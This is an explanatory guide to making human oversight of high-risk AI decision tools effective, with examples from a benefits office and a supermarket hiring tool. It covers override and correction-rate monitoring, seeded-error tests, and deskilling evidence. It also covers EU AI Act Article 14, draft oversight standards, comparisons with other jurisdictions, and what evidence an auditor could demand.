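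A system that passes its tests can still fail months later. The model may lose accuracy as claimants' circumstances change, the office may get busier, and caseworkers may stop checking a score that has been right for weeks. An office can keep four records to help it notice these problems.

Time per case is the easiest measure to check. If a proper check takes 12 minutes on average, the office should count the claims that caseworkers finish in under two minutes, because an average can hide these quick decisions. A quick decision can be fine, so if there is a cluster of them, the office should have those claims judged again before blaming anyone.

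The office should break down agreement by type of case. An overall rate of 91.5% may combine 99% for claims the model recommends stopping with 90% for the rest, which would be worrying if wrongful stops do the most harm. The office can add the comparison between groups of claimants to the same table.

Caseworkers' reliance on the model can drift slowly. The benefits office handles about 833 claims a month and expects 71 overrides, though the monthly count will usually vary between 55 and 87 by chance alone. If it falls to 45 and stays there, either the model has improved or the caseworkers have become less careful. These explanations call for opposite responses, and the office can't distinguish them from the override count. It can do so by seeding a few dozen errors of the same difficulty as those used at launch, because the caseworkers' correction rate on these should not fall just because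 the model has improved.

Skill is the hardest to track, because a caseworker who always sees the score never has to decide without it. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

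That is a large drop for a few months of exposure, but the study wasn't a randomised trial, so the patients examined without AI or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. The study also can't show whether the skill comes back with practice. The drop fits Bainbridge's argument that people who monitor a system lose abilities they no longer use. Faas and colleagues also list loss of skill among the risks of leaving the final decision to a person who works with AI.

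An office can check for this with little effort if it starts before launch, so that it has a baseline to compare later results with. Each caseworker decides 50 closed claims whose correct answers are known, without seeing the score, and repeats the exercise with fresh claims every six months. Fifty claims are too few to judge one person, because the margin of error can reach 14 percentage points, but the combined results of ten caseworkers would reveal a drop of the size seen in Poland.

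### Should an untested check count as a safeguard?

While EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) proposed that every high-risk system undergo a compulsory test of whether people can judge its advice and overrule it when necessary. Under this proposal, if people can't do so, or if they make matters worse, nobody should rely on human oversight for that system. Walter prefers testing oversight to abandoning it, because staff such as Allegheny's call workers have corrected many wrong scores.

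In its simplest form, his test compares the results under oversight with those that would have followed without human intervention. For a yes-or-no decision, this requires only the model's original output, the final decision and a re-judged answer for each case. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine goes further and calls for randomised trials as part of the approval process. It also proposes a stronger penalty, a ban on using a system in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases.

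Walter would also use the tests to improve oversight. He cites an experiment by Biermann, Horton and himself in which an explanation helped people notice that an algorithm was biased but didn't improve their decisions, while feedback on past decisions did both. The Parliament Magazine article describes a less encouraging experiment, in which people failed to learn to disregard bad recommendations even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. An office that plants errors can still give feedback by telling caseworkers the right answers, then check in its next round of tests whether that helped.

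Cost is a serious objection to compulsory tests, especially randomised trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change from 90% accuracy, an office needs roughly 3,500 claims with known answers in each group, which a small town can't afford. The provider could run one trial for all its customers, but the result might not apply to every office, because a careful team might review the scores in one and an overworked clerk in another. It is more practical for the provider to test the screen and the explanations once, with professionals from the field, and for each deployer to run a test with a few dozen seeded errors under its own working conditions.

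Tests can also be unrealistic. People check more carefully when they know they are being watched, and a morning's trial doesn't reproduce the boredom of the job. The Parliament Magazine article opens with the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, and it alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. A five-minute test might well have found the operator attentive. Seeding errors in everyday work avoids much of this problem, since caseworkers don't know which claims are tests, but this can only be done after launch. Lawmakers could therefore approve a system for a limited period and extend the approval only if the deployer's results from real use are good enough.

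Neither kind of test works well for failures that are rare and severe. If a system makes a disastrous error once in 100,000 cases, no office will see enough of them to calculate a correction rate, and caseworkers who catch 60% of ordinary mistakes may catch none of these. Simulations can show whether people can respond at all, such as whether a driver can take over in the time the car allows. If they can't, the provider has to design the machine to prevent the failure, because better training won't give the driver more time.

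## Meet the legal and technical standards for oversight

The EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. It lists what the overseer must be able to do, but sets no minimum correction rate or maximum false override rate. Technical standards should eventually turn this list into things a company can build and check, but the European standard on human oversight is still a draft.

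### Article 14, clause by clause

High-risk systems include those that sort CVs for recruiters or score people's credit, and some that help decide who gets public benefits, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the oversight rule as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its screens, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both from intended use and from foreseeable misuse. For example, a provider that sells a score as advice can easily foresee that busy staff will treat it as the decision.

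Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them in, for example by having the software continue a payment until a caseworker decides whether to stop it. The provider can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of every stopped payment.

Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

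- (a) She understands the system's relevant capacities and limits, and can monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected results. A screen like Allegheny's, which showed a score without its inputs, would make it hard to notice that a database was returning zeros.
- (b) She remains aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. This is a duty about awareness, and a caseworker can know all about automation bias and still accept a wrong score.
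- (c) She interprets the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available. The Act doesn't require an interpretable model or any particular kind of explanation. But a caseworker who thinks a score of 78 means a 78% chance of fraud, when it means something else, is not interpreting it correctly.
- (d) She can decide not to use the system in a particular case, and can disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing matters when the output has already taken effect, for instance when a payment has stopped.
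- (e) She can intervene or stop the system, which must then halt in a safe state. In a benefits office, that should mean that payments continue. A stop button that freezes every payment would be dangerous.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest.

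Of the four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, the list covers knowledge and power well but has little on self-control and nothing on intentions. An overseer who is exhausted, or whose bonus depends on accepting outputs, could still formally have all five abilities.

### What the provider owes and what the deployer owes

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, as activeMind.legal's *Article 13* sets out. The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limits, risks and oversight measures, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*. For the benefits office, useful instructions would state that the model is right in about 90% of claims and is less accurate for people who have recently changed jobs.

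Under Article 26, the deployer's main duty is to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer remains free to organise its own resources for this (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*), so the office decides how many caseworkers to employ and how long each has for a claim. The Act doesn't specify a number of minutes, but if a proper check takes 12 minutes and the office allows five, it would struggle to argue that its caseworkers have the necessary support.

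Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's division of duties between providers and deployers fits the causes of automation bias badly. Only the provider has an explicit duty to make overseers aware of the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the working environment, much of the training and whether staff have to answer for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Articles 14 and 26 together as requiring deployers to address the causes they control as well. They call this reading plausible, but a court could disagree.

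In *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find similar gaps in the Act. They criticise how it divides duties between provider and deployer, and its lack of rules on organisation-wide oversight and on how long human oversight should last. Without organisation-wide oversight, errors that show up only across many files may go unnoticed, because Article 26 doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for looking for them.

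A deployer can also become a provider without developing anything. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) says this happens when an organisation uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, or puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system. An employer that uses a chatbot to sift CVs could therefore have to document the risks, assess the system's conformity and register it, as well as supervise the recruiter who uses it.

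According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, which include many medical devices. The same site's *Article 13* gives the same dates for the provider's duty of transparency. The original deadline for Annex III was 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Providers still have reason to start early, because documenting a system's risks is harder once development has finished.

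### Standards and guidelines that should fill in the details

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing technical standards for the Act at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The provider of a hiring tool normally assesses its own conformity, so such a standard could in practice define adequate oversight.

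Logging, transparency and human oversight were originally part of one draft, prEN 18229-1. A non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still refers to it by the title that covers all three. The draft now has three parts. Part 1 covers only logging (iTeh, *AI trustworthiness framework*), Part 2 covers transparency (StandICT.eu, *AI trustworthiness framework*), and Part 3, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. The German standards body DIN published Part 3 for comment on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

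The contents list that DIN published shows where the draft goes beyond the wording of the Act:

| Subject | AI Act | Draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No explicit rule on reaction time | Clause on the "reaction timeframe" |
| Workload | "Necessary support" | Clause on "overload and conflict" |
| Automation bias | Awareness | Separate clauses on awareness and testing |
| When people oversee | While the system is in use | Continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review afterwards |
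| When nobody can react in time | No explicit rule | Clause on the technical infeasibility of real-time intervention |

It is easy to check whether reviewers can act in time. If a hiring tool sends rejection emails an hour after scoring, and recruiters review the scores the next morning, the recruiters can't stop a wrong rejection. The provider could fix this by holding the emails until someone has reviewed the scores.

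The clause on testing could matter most. If it is kept, providers will need some evidence of how people behave with the system, as well as a paragraph in the manual about bias. A provider could easily pass by testing rested volunteers on obvious errors, so how much the clause protects people will depend on who takes the test, how many wrong outputs it contains and what result counts as a pass.

BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service. A benefits office that buys its model will therefore get better evidence from the provider, but probably little direct guidance on staffing.

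Who writes the standards also matters, because they determine much of what the Act requires in practice. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Companies that sell AI systems benefit from a standard that is easy to pass, while a claimant is unlikely to know that the standard exists.

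International standards can help an organisation plan, but following one doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity in the EU. ISO/IEC 42105 gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft open for comment until 16 February 2026. Corrêa and colleagues say the standard applies to every type of organisation and to a system's whole life cycle, which is broader than Article 14's focus on systems in use. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification, describes approaches to making AI systems explainable and can help a provider choose one.

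The Commission's guidelines so far cover which systems count as high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on how to comply will follow separately. The Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The consultation on the drafts ran until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

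Under the drafts, according to Mondaq, human involvement does not stop a system from being high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. An employer therefore can't escape the rules by having a recruiter approve each rejection.

### Other countries' definitions

Some other laws let organisations avoid restrictions by involving a person in the decision. California's privacy regulations restrict technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. A business avoids these restrictions if a qualified person with the right authority reviews the output and makes the decision. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as fully automated only if there is no "meaningful human involvement". US law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations,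 so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making and the US government's 2025 memorandum M-25-21 each apply to that country's federal agencies. The table describes the named version of each rule, and later amendments may have changed the details.

| Rule | Information | Competence | Authority | Proof of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | System's limits and how to interpret its output | Necessary competence and training | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | Oversight must be effective, but no set test |
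| California privacy regulations (2025) | The output and other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision | None in the definition |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | "Meaningful" involvement | Not specified |
| UK Information Commissioner's AI guidance (older than the 2025 Act) | All available data and other relevant factors | Competent to reject the recommendation | Can reject the recommendation | Reviewers who routinely agree should be able to show that they assessed the cases |
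| Canada's directive (first issued 2019) | Documentation of the system | Training for high-impact systems | A person makes the final decision for high-impact systems | Testing and monitoring of the system |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Enough to interpret and act on the output | Regular training and assessment | Intervention suited to high-impact uses | Testing of the system before use |
| US Food and Drug Administration's condition (2016 law) | Basis of the recommendation | A health professional | Need not rely primarily on the software | None in the condition |

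California defines the reviewer's role most clearly, and an employer could easily turn its definition into a job description. But a reviewer who fits that definition could still miss most of the tool's errors. The proof column is the weakest throughout. Several rules require tests of the system, but none clearly requires an organisation to measure how often its reviewers correct wrong outputs.

This is more worrying where human review removes other protections. A Californian employer that appoints a reviewer may no longer have to follow the rules for automated decisions, so it has a financial reason to claim that the review is real. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an employer has the same duties however careful its reviewer is.

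### What would convince an auditor

Suppose a supermarket chain in the EU buys a hiring tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting everyone below 40. The chain gets 11,000 applications a year, or 50 per working day, and the tool recommends rejecting 30 of those 50. Two recruiters review the recommendations. The tool is high-risk, its developer is the provider, and the chain is the deployer.

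Companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart can show who is responsible but not whether she can do the job. An auditor could ask for better evidence on each point:

| Duty | Paper only | Evidence of real oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool | A slide saying that AI can make mistakes | Known error rates for different kinds of CV, and recruiters' results on a test about them |
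| Remain aware of automation bias | A signed form about automation bias | Recruiters' correction and false override rates on seeded errors |
| Interpret the score | A note that the score "reflects suitability" | Recruiters' own explanations of several scores, checked against how the tool works |
| Disregard, override or reverse | A screenshot of the override button | Logs of rejected applicants whom recruiters put back, and proof that these applicants got interviews |
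| Stop the tool | A telephone number for the IT department | A drill showing how long it took to stop, and that no rejection emails went out afterwards |
| Competence, authority and support | An organisational chart | Training records, hours set aside for reviews, and written protection for recruiters who override |

The provider should supply some of this evidence, such as error rates and tests of the screen with professional recruiters. The supermarket has to produce the rest, because the provider doesn't know how busy the supermarket's recruiters are.

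Time stamps are an easy way to check how long reviewers spend on each decision. A recruiter who confirms 30 rejections in four minutes spends an average of eight seconds on each. That may be enough when an applicant for a driving job has no licence, but not to judge whether the tool misinterpreted an applicant's work history.

The auditor also needs to compare groups of applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a similar tool whose provider treats a result as unfair when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 75%, which counts as unfair. Among ten women and ten men, that difference is one person and could easily be due to chance, but among 1,000 of each it is 100 people, which would almost never occur by chance.

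The overseer isn't bound by the provider's 80% threshold, because EU discrimination law doesn't set a fixed percentage. A tool can still discriminate at a ratio of 85%, and there may be a legitimate reason for a ratio of 75%. The supermarket should therefore write down who must investigate a low ratio, within how many days, and who can switch off the tool in the meantime. Otherwise, the dashboard could display 75% in red without anyone having to act on it.

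Good evidence under the AI Act doesn't settle whether a decision is automated under Article 22 of the data protection regulation. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a decision can still count as automated if it rests decisively on the score, even when the overseer has had the right training.

### A duty that is hard to prove

Suppose a recruiter accepts a hiring tool's wrong score and a qualified applicant loses the chance of a job. To prove that the provider failed in its duty under Article 14(4)(b), someone would have to show that the recruiter wasn't aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and nobody can tell from one wrong decision whether the recruiter deferred to the tool, misread the CV or simply agreed with the score. Psychologists normally detect the bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, which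 would usually be too slow and expensive to repeat for a court case.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that informing people through a warning in the manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can know whether a warning was effective without checking. For now, they expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the training material, the logs and the time stamps.

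They also doubt that anyone can always say what the right decision would have been. This objection is strong for hiring, where two good managers may disagree about who would make the better cashier. It is weaker for a benefits claim, where an investigator can find out whose salary it was. Even in hiring, some errors are clear, such as when a tool overlooks a driving licence or reads parental leave as unemployment. An employer can deliberately insert such errors and measure how recruiters respond. This would show a regulator whether the oversight generally works, though it wouldn't prove what happened in one applicant's case.

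The Act also names only automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a tool's output. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers might respond by designing tools that encourage people to override them too often. If a hiring tool cast doubt on every score, for example, reviewers might reject some qualified applicants it had rightly recommended for interviews.

Another gap is that some systems escape the high-risk category. Article 6(3) can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, such as a tool that checks a completed human assessment, and the provider decides whether the exemption applies. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a tool too, yet Article 14's clause on automation bias wouldn't protect them because the article covers only high-risk systems. The gap is smaller for the supermarket's tool, since the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk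 if it profiles people. Osborne Clarke also expects the exemption to be narrower than many providers think.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

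The committee's test is hard to meet. Radiologists and estate agents both shifted their judgements towards a number they had seen, so a recruiter who always sees the score first may find it hard to show that her view is independent. Recording her own judgement on a sample of CVs before seeing the scores would give her some evidence. The test would also clarify what "meaningful" means in the UK's 2025 Act. So far it is only a recommendation, as are the committee's proposals for an AI bill, prior approval of high-risk systems and an independent oversight body.

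### The case for flexible wording

Words such as "necessary" and "appropriate" can make it seem that lawmakers should write exact rules instead. In the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how to give the overseer competence and authority or how to enforce the requirement. The complaint fairly describes Article 26, but it is overstated because Article 14 lists specific abilities and the Act provides for fines.

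Exact rules would also have problems, because Article 14 covers systems as different as an insulin pump and a CV filter. A stop button might be vital on the pump but nearly useless on the filter, where the harm comes from individual rejections that go unnoticed. Requiring at least ten minutes per decision would help a benefits claimant but would be absurd for an alarm in intensive care. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that a fixed list of measures would miss such differences, and that researchers still don't fully understand what causes automation bias or how it interacts with algorithm aversion.

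Research findings also change. If lawmakers had required explanations beside every output in 2020, hospitals might now have to display heatmaps that do little to help doctors catch errors. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the current "state of research" on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence. The standards could include a checklist verified by psychologists or require a test of each oversight arrangement. Laux and Ruschemeier consider the test a possible gold standard but doubt that lawmakers would require it for every high-risk system, given the cost.

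A state-of-research clause would work well for a large provider with psychologists on its staff. A small town that buys a benefits model would find it much harder to follow, and a checklist could become just another form to sign. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm in a minute that a button exists, but has to examine many cases to find out whether people press it at the right time.

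Flexibility is easier to defend in the choice of oversight measures than in the proof that they work. The supermarket knows better than a lawmaker whether its recruiters need a new screen, fewer CVs or more training, but that knowledge doesn't justify deciding that its oversight works without checking. A standard could leave the choice of measures open and still require the supermarket to report its recruiters' correction rate and false override rate, the number of cases used to calculate them and the kinds of errors it tested. The requirement could be lighter for small deployers, which could pool their results with others that use the same tool under similar conditions.
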